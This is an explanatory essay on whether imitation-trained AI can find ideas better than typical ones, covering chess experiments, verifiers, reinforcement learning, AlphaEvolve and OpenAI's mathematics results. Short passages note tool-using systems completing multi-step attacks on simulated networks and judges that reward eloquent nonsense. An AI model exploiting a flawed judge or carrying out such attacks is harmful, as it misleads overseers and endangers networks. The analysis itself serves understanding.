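Lowering the temperature makes the output more predictable and, in this example, worse. Raising it helps a little, but the average is only 63 even at an extremely high temperature, where all three answers are equally likely. In real text, a high temperature would also produce a lot of nonsense. Temperature can widen or narrow the gap in probability between common and rare answers, but it never changes their order, so it cannot make C the most likely answer.

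### When the most common answer is also the best

The same procedure works well with different data. Suppose that in some chess position 40 per cent of experts play the best move and the rest split evenly among twelve different errors, with 5 per cent making each. Plain sampling finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, and sampling at T = 0.5 finds it 84 per cent of the time. A model that always takes the most common move is always right, because the best move only has to be more common than any single error, even if most experts miss it.

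If 40 per cent of the experts are right in this position, those experts do as well as the model here. Over a whole game, however, the model outperforms every individual expert, provided that different experts make mistakes in different positions. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalises this as a theorem. In its set-up, a randomly chosen expert answers each question, and the model learns from unlimited data. A reward function scores every answer, but the model never receives the scores. The model "transcends" its experts if its expected reward exceeds the best expert's.

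Their first result favours the sceptic. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the highest of R₁, …, Rₖ

An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. Under these assumptions, plain imitation never beats the best expert.

Under the theorem about low temperatures, by contrast, a model sampled at any sufficiently low temperature beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most common answer does. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for temperature, with the same limit as T approaches zero.) Choosing the most common answer amounts to a vote among the experts. The researchers prove that this vote beats the best expert when a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks one at random. It also does so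 when several experts are each perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of the areas. In both cases the errors are spread across the wrong answers, while the correct responses all agree.

The researchers then tested the idea on chess. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from about a billion games on the website Lichess. Each model received the games only as text, with no picture of the board and no rules, and learned to predict the next character. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

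With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere puts the first at about 1450. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent, but the estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from a small number of positions, probably those where one bad move would have lost the game.

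Zhang and colleagues suggest that a chess player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. In positions common enough to compare, they found that moves varied least in the dataset with the highest maximum player rating. This fits the theory, though they compared only three datasets. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, so the effect is not limited to chess.

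The experiment shows that an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, but the improvement is limited. It comes from removing random slips, which is different from having a new idea, and Zhang and colleagues write that their work offers no evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach. The model trained on the weakest players would still lose to Stockfish's lowest tested level more often than it won.

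### Errors that people share

A vote fails when many people make the same mistake. If 45 per cent of players make the same tempting blunder and 40 per cent find the best move, a model that picks the most common move will pick the blunder every time.

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633 trained on every scientific text written up to then. If asked about Galileo's view that the Earth goes round the Sun, they argue, the model would call him deluded, because Aristotle, Ptolemy and centuries of textbooks that put the Earth at the centre would far outnumber Copernicus in the data. They add that it would probably endorse astrology, which the respected astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print. In their view, a language model has no access to truth except through the frequency of claims, so it says something true only because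 people happened to write the true claim more often.

Frequency is a less crude guide than this suggests, because a model learns which answers are common in each context. A lawyer and a doctor who are always right about their own field and always wrong about the other's would each score 50 per cent on a test split evenly between the two fields. If the lawyer writes nine-tenths of the text about law and the doctor nine-tenths of the text about medicine, a model that copies the frequencies of their answers scores 90 per cent. The negative result by Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer any question.

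Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this kind of routing with invented facts. They gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about fictional people and places, had each expert write paragraphs, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the result. When the experts' errors were random, 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts produced a model that was right more than 80 per cent of the time. In another experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition: on the whole, the expert who is better on a question must also write more about it.

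Galileo's case violates that condition. The people who wrote most about the heavens were considered experts at the time, and most of them were wrong. The objection therefore doesn't refute the thought experiment, but the thought experiment shows less about machines than Felin and Holweg want it to, because a typical scholar with the same library would probably have rejected Galileo too. Galileo also had observations from his telescope that could not be abstracted from older books. Felin and Holweg stress that theories lead people to run experiments and produce new data. They add in a footnote that they are discussing past and present AI, and that future systems might replicate the human reasoning they describe.

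### Representing an idea apart from its wording

A network that stored only strings of words could not select the best idea from a dataset. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in people and machines, points out in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* that people apply concepts to new situations by analogy. Babies learn concepts before words, while a language model starts with words and has to derive concepts from them.

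Researchers can use chess to check whether a model gets that far, because they know what is on the board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model to predict the next character in records of human games, which list moves but never describe the board. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the numbers inside the network, to identify what stood on each square. The probes were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent for probes on a network with random weights.

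A probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use. Karvonen therefore deleted a piece from the model's internal representation of the board and left the written record unchanged. After the deletion, 92 per cent of the model's moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41 per cent without the deletion. The model's moves therefore depended on a board position that it had derived and that the text never states.

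The model also estimated how strong the players were. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7 per cent against Stockfish's weakest level. He then calculated the difference between the network's typical internal state in strong players' games and in weak players' games, and added it to the network's state during play. This raised the win rate to 43.2 per cent. He suggests that the model had treated the random moves as a sign of weak players and so played weak moves itself. In games from the normal starting position, the same change raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent.

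Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, separated what a model represents from what it chooses. They studied Maia-2, which predicts the move that a chess player of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They selected positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it simulates a weak player but finds the best move when it simulates a strong one. They then trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts in the model, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96 per cent accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the simulated player's strength, so the blunders did not come from a missing concept.

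Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which converts the network's internal numbers into a move. In the lowest skill band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The model already had the knowledge needed for a good move, and had used it to predict a bad one because a weak player would have played badly. A test of ordinary output alone could badly underestimate what a model has learned. But the researchers had to supply the best moves as targets for the retraining, and they had chosen positions where the model could already find those moves when it simulated a strong player.

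These results are strong evidence for representation in a game with exact rules, but weaker evidence about an idea like natural selection, because nobody can correctly label every page of text for it. They also don't show how well such a representation carries over to unfamiliar problems, which puzzle tests such as ARC-AGI try to measure.

### Combining ideas

A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI asked whether models could write their own training text. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter, replied that in most domains such synthetic data "can only summarize knowledge that's already in the training set", and that only interaction with the external world produces new knowledge. Another reader replied that academic fields are isolated from one another, so a person who reached the frontier of all of them would probably have many new ideas.

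Both of them have a point, because a dataset can imply something that none of its contributors knows. One person may know who wrote a book and another where that writer was born, but neither alone can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of two-step question. They trained a larger model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge, then asked questions that required facts from two different experts. The model answered 34 per cent correctly, while a shortcut based on which words often occur together scored 20 per cent. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored above 60 per cent.

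Imitation can therefore yield a conclusion that no contributor could have reached alone. But although the model could recall almost all the individual facts, it failed on most of the combined questions unless it wrote down the link between the facts. Combining true facts is also easier than combining proposals, because the result is certain to be true, whereas two good proposals about traffic may make a bad one together. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover "skill discovery". Lee's claim still holds for facts that no text implies. His example is a new rocket, which somebody has to build and test however quickly a million AIs could design it.

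The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring what a set of rules allows, and changing the rules. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) concludes that a system trained only on a given distribution is capable of the first two at most, though it acknowledges that other forms of training might in theory overcome this limit.

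In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar case from the history of physics. He accepts that language models are good at finding patterns in data and are rapidly getting better at formal proof. He thinks a modern one could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, but he argues that it could not arrive at those assumptions itself. When Einstein started work, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation, and astronomers explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached his assumptions by imagining physical situations, and that machines would need realistic simulations of the world to do the same.

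Zahavy's argument explains well why prediction error is a poor guide to a new theory when the old one already predicts almost everything. But his paper is a position paper about one discovery, and he tested no model on the task. By his own account, an AI might have noticed that Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism were inconsistent, which was part of Einstein's motive. General relativity wasn't in the books of 1907, even as a minority view, so Zahavy is asking for more than the best idea in a dataset. Someone could accept his argument and still expect a machine to find the best of ten thousand existing proposals.

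### Judging by a standard

In *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, the computer scientist Walid Saba bases a capability-limits argument on judgement alone. He reasons that to cause harm deliberately, a system has to pursue a goal through a series of subgoals. It has to know that it has achieved each subgoal before it moves on to the next, so it has to know what has become true. Saba argues that language models take in text but cannot decide which fragments of it are true. He concludes that they cannot carry out a harmful plan and calls talk of an existential threat silly.

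The argument uses "deciding what is true" in two senses. A system that has only the books of Ptolemy and Copernicus will find it hard to decide who was right, but one that has just tried a password can easily tell from the reply whether it worked. Saba is writing about "passive" models, and his premise is reasonable for a model with no tools. It fails for current systems with tools, some of which have completed 32-step attacks on simulated networks, where the later steps depended on the success of earlier ones.

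Language models judge ideas much less well where no such reply is available. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) reports a test in which models scored the novelty of research ideas and justified their scores. The justifications were mostly reliable and supported by evidence, but the scores agreed less well with those of human judges. Models designed to reason at length did slightly better. A model can evidently write sensibly about an idea and still give it the wrong score. However, the human scores are also opinions, and novelty is only one standard for judging an idea.

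A model can acquire some judgement by imitation, because its training data include reviews, marks and arguments about what is good, and it can learn to predict them. But it would inherit the opinions of the people it imitates, so a model trained on the prevailing opinions of 1633 would have rated Galileo's work poorly.

Of the four abilities, imitation can clearly supply representation, at least where researchers have been able to check. It also supplies some combination, and it supplies selection when the best answer is the most common one in its context. It does not supply a standard independent of what people have written. The sceptic is therefore right about the training objective, but wrong to infer that the output can never be better than the typical contribution, or even than the best contributor's work. When the best idea is rare and nothing in the text marks it out, a system needs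 another signal, such as a verifier or the rewards used in reinforcement learning.

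## How systems can find ideas better than the typical one

An imitating model lacks an independent standard of quality, but developers can supply one. They can keep the best of many answers the model produces, train it to give high-scoring answers more often, or let it improve on its own best attempts over many rounds. All of these methods need a judge to score the answers. The judge can be a person, another model, or a verifier such as a proof checker.

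### Drawing many candidates

In the earlier example, an imitating model gave answer A (worth 40 marks) 60 per cent of the time, B (60 marks) 30 per cent and C (90 marks) 10 per cent. A single draw misses C with probability 0.9. Twenty independent draws all miss it with probability 0.9²⁰, so:

P(at least one C) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If a judge always picks the best answer in the batch, the average mark rises from 51 to 86. The model hasn't been retrained and still gives A more often than any other answer, but the judge rejects A whenever the batch contains a better one.

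But most judges make mistakes. Twenty draws contain on average twelve A's, six B's and two C's. Suppose the judge passes every C and rejects every B, but wrongly passes 5 per cent of the A's. It then passes on average two C's and 0.6 of an A, so about three quarters of the answers it passes are right. Drawing more answers doesn't improve that share, because the number of wrongly passed A's grows in proportion to the number of C's.

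The share depends heavily on how rare the right answer is. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and the judge passes every right answer and a fraction f of all the others, then:

share of passed answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

| How often the model gives the right answer | Share right if the judge passes 5% of the others | Share right if it passes 0.1% of the others |
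|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% |

If a correct answer turns up once in a thousand draws and the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty, almost all the answers it accepts will be wrong. A proof checker should never accept a false proof, so every proof it accepts should be correct, and rarer proofs only take more computing time to find. The judge therefore limits what this method can find, and its accuracy matters most for the unusual ideas that sceptics think a machine will miss.

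A judge with a consistent weakness is worse than one that errs at random. Suppose one answer in a hundred is eloquent nonsense worth 10 marks, replacing some of the A's, and the judge always gives it 95 but marks everything else correctly. The answer the judge keeps averages 51 marks with one draw and 73 with twenty, but only 21 with two hundred, because a batch that large usually contains the nonsense. *CVEvolve* (2026), which presents a system that designs algorithms for processing scientific data, similarly warns that a search driven by a metric can fit its development data too closely unless somebody also tests the result on data the search did not use.

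### Training on the judge's scores

Drawing twenty answers for every question is expensive. Reinforcement learning moves much of that cost into training, where the judge's scores make good answers more probable. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With that penalty, the best possible result of training has an exact form:

new p(y) = old p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

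Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If C gets a reward of 1, A and B get nothing, and β is about 0.23, the exponential multiplies C's weight by 81. This moves the odds of C from 1:9 to 9:1, so the model now gives C 90 per cent of the time, whereas changing the temperature could not have made C the most likely answer.

The formula also means that an answer with an old probability of zero has a new probability of zero, whatever its reward. Language models give almost any string of text some tiny probability, so exact zeros are rare. But the practical effect is similar, because the judge can't reward a good answer that the model never produces during training.

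### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Yue and colleagues tested it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by comparing base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. The comparison covered mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, across several model families and training algorithms. They measured performance with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, for instance with a single attempt, but the base models solved more when k was large.

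A test with two problems shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of its attempts and the other in 1 per cent. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90 per cent, but the model then relies so heavily on the methods that worked there that its success rate on the harder one drops to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 5.5 per cent. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

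A model given many attempts can succeed by lucky guessing, especially when the answer is a short number. But Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning itself and found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning the trained models used. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

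Liu and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. Their model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The two findings are compatible if short training mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, while long training on varied problems can add new ones. A small model also has more room for improvement, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also defended the claim that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks, using a curriculum, or planned order of training problems.

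The distinction between teaching a model new steps and making existing steps more likely matters less for judging risk than it seems. Consider a task with ten steps. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time finishes the task, on average, once in ten billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90 per cent, the model finishes in about 35 per cent of attempts. In practice, the model can now do a task that it could not do before, even if training only made existing steps more likely. The base model could catch up by retrying each step until it succeeded, but it would need a verifier for every step, and few long tasks come with one.

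Yue's finding, which sceptics cite, supports a limit on what reinforcement learning adds to imitation, but it also counts against the claim that imitation yields only typical answers. If a base model can produce a correct solution once in several hundred attempts, it can reach a solution that is far from typical.

### Evolutionary search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds on its own earlier results instead of drawing each candidate afresh. Its candidates are computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a method of computing on encrypted data, describes the procedure:

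1. A person writes instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system compiles the new programs and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs join the database, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The system also keeps some variety in the database, for example by developing separate populations of programs side by side. Otherwise, one early success could crowd out every alternative.

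Keeping partial successes greatly reduces the number of tries a search needs. Suppose a good program needs three improvements, and the model proposes each of them one time in ten. Starting from scratch, it has to make all three at once, which happens once in a thousand tries. If the system can detect each improvement separately and build on it, the model needs about ten tries for each, or thirty in all. This works only when the evaluator scores partial progress. A pass-or-fail evaluator doesn't, unless somebody divides the problem into smaller claims.

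In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians and AI researchers mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. The system evolved programs that search for mathematical objects, rather than writing the objects down directly. One idea from the language model, which takes a lot of computing to produce, could therefore guide many calculations that each take little. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists other applications, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits for AI chips, multiplying matrices and training language models more efficiently.

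Other groups have reproduced the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. More recent systems give the model more control. In AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes candidates inside a loop that people designed, while in *AgentDiscover* (2026) an agent runs the search itself and a verifier scores what it finds. The system clears the agent's working memory from time to time, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

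People still have to supply the standard, which can be hard. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer the system towards valid solutions. Often they could not say exactly what they wanted until they had seen what the system did with an earlier description. AlphaEvolve thus shows that a language model can contribute to results that no programmer had found, but not that the model could identify which results were worth finding.

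### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics suits these methods unusually well. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step, so a system can try any number of ideas and discard the ones that fail. Also, if a problem really was open, its solution cannot be a copy of an answer in the training data.

People have misjudged whether that last condition was met. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed the model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful retrieval rather than new mathematics.

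Within a year, Bloom had helped to build a much stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Systems had to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Any solution had to be good enough for a high-level journal if a person had produced it. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had an offline library of mathematical papers but no internet access.

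Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 2 of the 68 problems. The model disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varied software, which brought the total to five.

| Problem number | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
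|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Repeated attempts helped with some of these problems, as expected when each attempt is another chance to succeed. Spending more also helped, since every success on the three additional problems cost more than the original limit of $300. But another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed, and the five solutions took over $220,000 of computing in total. Epoch AI calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

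A model could have a correct idea and still score poorly on Epoch's test, because it had to translate its proof into Lean as well as find it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The model's argument was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem that mathematicians can cite.

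GPT-6 Astra never solved 63 of the problems, which supports the claim that AI seldom solves problems of this kind. But the five it did solve are counterexamples to the stronger claim that a system trained on a dataset cannot produce an idea better than the typical one in it. No training text contained the answers, and professional mathematicians had not found them. The solutions may still combine known techniques in new ways, and mathematicians will need time to judge how original they are.

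### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published far more results at once, releasing 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had largely written them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 benchmark conjectures as solved, many of them through this release. The solutions from OpenAI's release don't count towards Epoch's scores, because OpenAI did not work under the benchmark's rules.

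The release is less informative about how often the model succeeds. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem are still too hard for the model.

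OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. These corrections affected a small part of the release, but people had not yet had time to read most of it.

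In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Lean proofs covered about 42 per cent of the main results, a figure taken from OpenAI's repository. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series on mathematics and AI, had put the share at about a third. OpenAI promised to keep adding formal proofs, which may explain the difference. Sutherland expects most of the results without formal proofs to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

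Computers may soon be able to check much more mathematics. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, and when Meta tried to translate 26 textbooks automatically in May 2026, the result was full of errors. But in September, agents from Anthropic formalised the long and difficult proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. Quanta Magazine reports that by November the same job took 30 hours. The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. As translation gets faster, systems can check more of their own mathematical ideas, and the plain errors of reasoning in the first column of mistakes in OpenAI's release should become rarer.

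### What a proof checker leaves open

Even a perfect checker only confirms that a particular formal statement follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to check that it is the intended statement. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).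 OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, raised a deeper problem. In October, the company announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of another prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the prize problem, that form counts only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a harsh critic who accuses OpenAI of hype, and press reports he cites say that the physicists who vetted the result affirmed it. But his objection doesn't depend on an error in the code, because a computer can verify every line of a proof that answers an easier question than the one people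 asked.

A checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting, so even in mathematics, the subject with the best verifier, people still judge which results matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas said the release marked the start of a new era. For a separate collection of unsolved problems, Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade the significance of each problem, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

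People also need to understand the ideas that systems find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. A proof that nobody can follow may still be correct, and for some purposes that is enough. But it is less useful as an idea, because people cannot easily apply it elsewhere.

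The origin of the questions is harder to establish. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the October problems, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model helped choose what to investigate, though people at the company still selected what to publish. In the Navier–Stokes case, by contrast, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. The company denies it. A proof checker cannot settle this dispute because it only checks whether an argument is valid.

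### Fields without a verifier

Most ideas are harder to check than theorems or programs. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often lack an evaluator that is cheap, clear and reliable. Without one, somebody has to run an experiment or rely on the opinion of a person or a model.

Two studies of research proposals show how misleading such opinions can be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural-language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', though slightly less feasible. The experiment also exposed a weakness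 in drawing many candidates, since only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the model generated on a topic were distinct. Twenty draws give an 88 per cent chance of finding an answer like C only if they are independent, and many draws from a model that keeps repeating itself add nothing new.

However, the reviewers had read proposals for ideas that nobody had tried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a person or a model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the source of the idea. Scores fell further for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and overall quality, and the model's earlier advantage disappeared.

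So experts who read a proposal tend to overrate a machine's ideas relative to how well they work in practice, and generating more proposals for the same reviewers could make matters worse. Carrying out the ideas is a better test, but a slow one. One researcher would need about ten years to try all 200 distinct ideas from a single topic at 100 hours each. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones may produce better ideas, but someone would still have to find out which ideas are better.

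Kirgis and colleagues used more recent agents and a different kind of judge in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results, which they could compare with their own work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers in print.

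The agents completed all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original researchers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may undervalue a different approach. Still, the contrast within each project is informative. An agent can see whether its code runs and correct it, but it has no comparable signal for whether an experiment answers an open-ended question. The outcome alone does not show whether the agents never had a good idea or had one and failed to recognise it.

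The capability-limits argument depends on whether the problem an AI system would have to solve has a verifier. Attacks on computer networks usually have one, so search and reinforcement learning can take a system well beyond typical methods. Designing a pathogen worse than any natural one is much harder for these methods, because no program can score a design reliably and every real test takes laboratory work. A sceptic who says that AI will not soon find the best idea in such a field therefore has some evidence. But that evidence is about how hard it is to judge ideas, which becomes easier whenever somebody builds a faster or more accurate test.

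## Testing whether a system can abstract

People who think AI cannot abstract usually point to problems that a system got wrong, and their critics point to high scores. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because a system may fail for reasons unrelated to abstraction, or succeed without being able to abstract. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish performance, which is how well someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test should measure.

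### A procedure for checking a claimed inability

1. State the ability precisely enough that a result could refute the claim. "Cannot abstract" is too vague. "Cannot find a rule in three examples and apply it to a case that looks different" is testable.
2. Choose tasks that require the ability. Ordinary addition is a poor test of arithmetic, because a system may have memorised the sums. In base 9, which has no digit 9, 27 + 15 is 43, and a system that relies on familiar sums will answer 42.
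3. Exclude anything the system may have met in training. Testers can write new puzzles, keep them private, or change the surface of old ones, for instance by replacing every digit with a symbol.
4. Elicit fully. The system should get the instructions, tools, memory and computing budget that a determined user would give it, but no hints about the solution.
5. Compare it with people under the same conditions, including the format of the problem, the number of attempts and the aids allowed.
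6. Inspect how it reached its answers, by asking for the rule as well as the result, by varying the problem, or by examining the network's internal state.

Failing a test is weak evidence that a system cannot abstract unless the testers tried thoroughly to elicit the ability. A system may also pass without abstracting if the tasks can be solved another way or the answers were in its training data, so a pass under those conditions is weak evidence too.

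Several of these controls also appear in a checklist in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025). The paper argues that a language model extrapolates from patterns in its training data, and that the prompt determines which patterns it uses. It says that evidence against this view would be a model that still solves unfamiliar kinds of problem after testers have altered the prompts to rule out help from those patterns. A claim that a system lacks an ability can't be tested unless it specifies what result would count against it.

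### The study behind "no existential threat"

Sceptics who claim that AI poses no existential threat often cite *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2024), a study by Lu and colleagues from the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt. It tests an idea from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. If planning or deception could appear in the same way, tests of today's model would give little assurance about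 the next one.

Lu and colleagues proposed a less alarming explanation, in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a base model can answer 12, because the examples show that the task is to add the two numbers and then add one.

To test this explanation, the researchers varied whether the prompt contained examples and whether the model had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses. According to the survey, they used 22 tasks and four families of models: GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon. Without examples or instruction tuning, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks, one that required recalling facts about Hinduism and one that tested the grammar of nonsense words.

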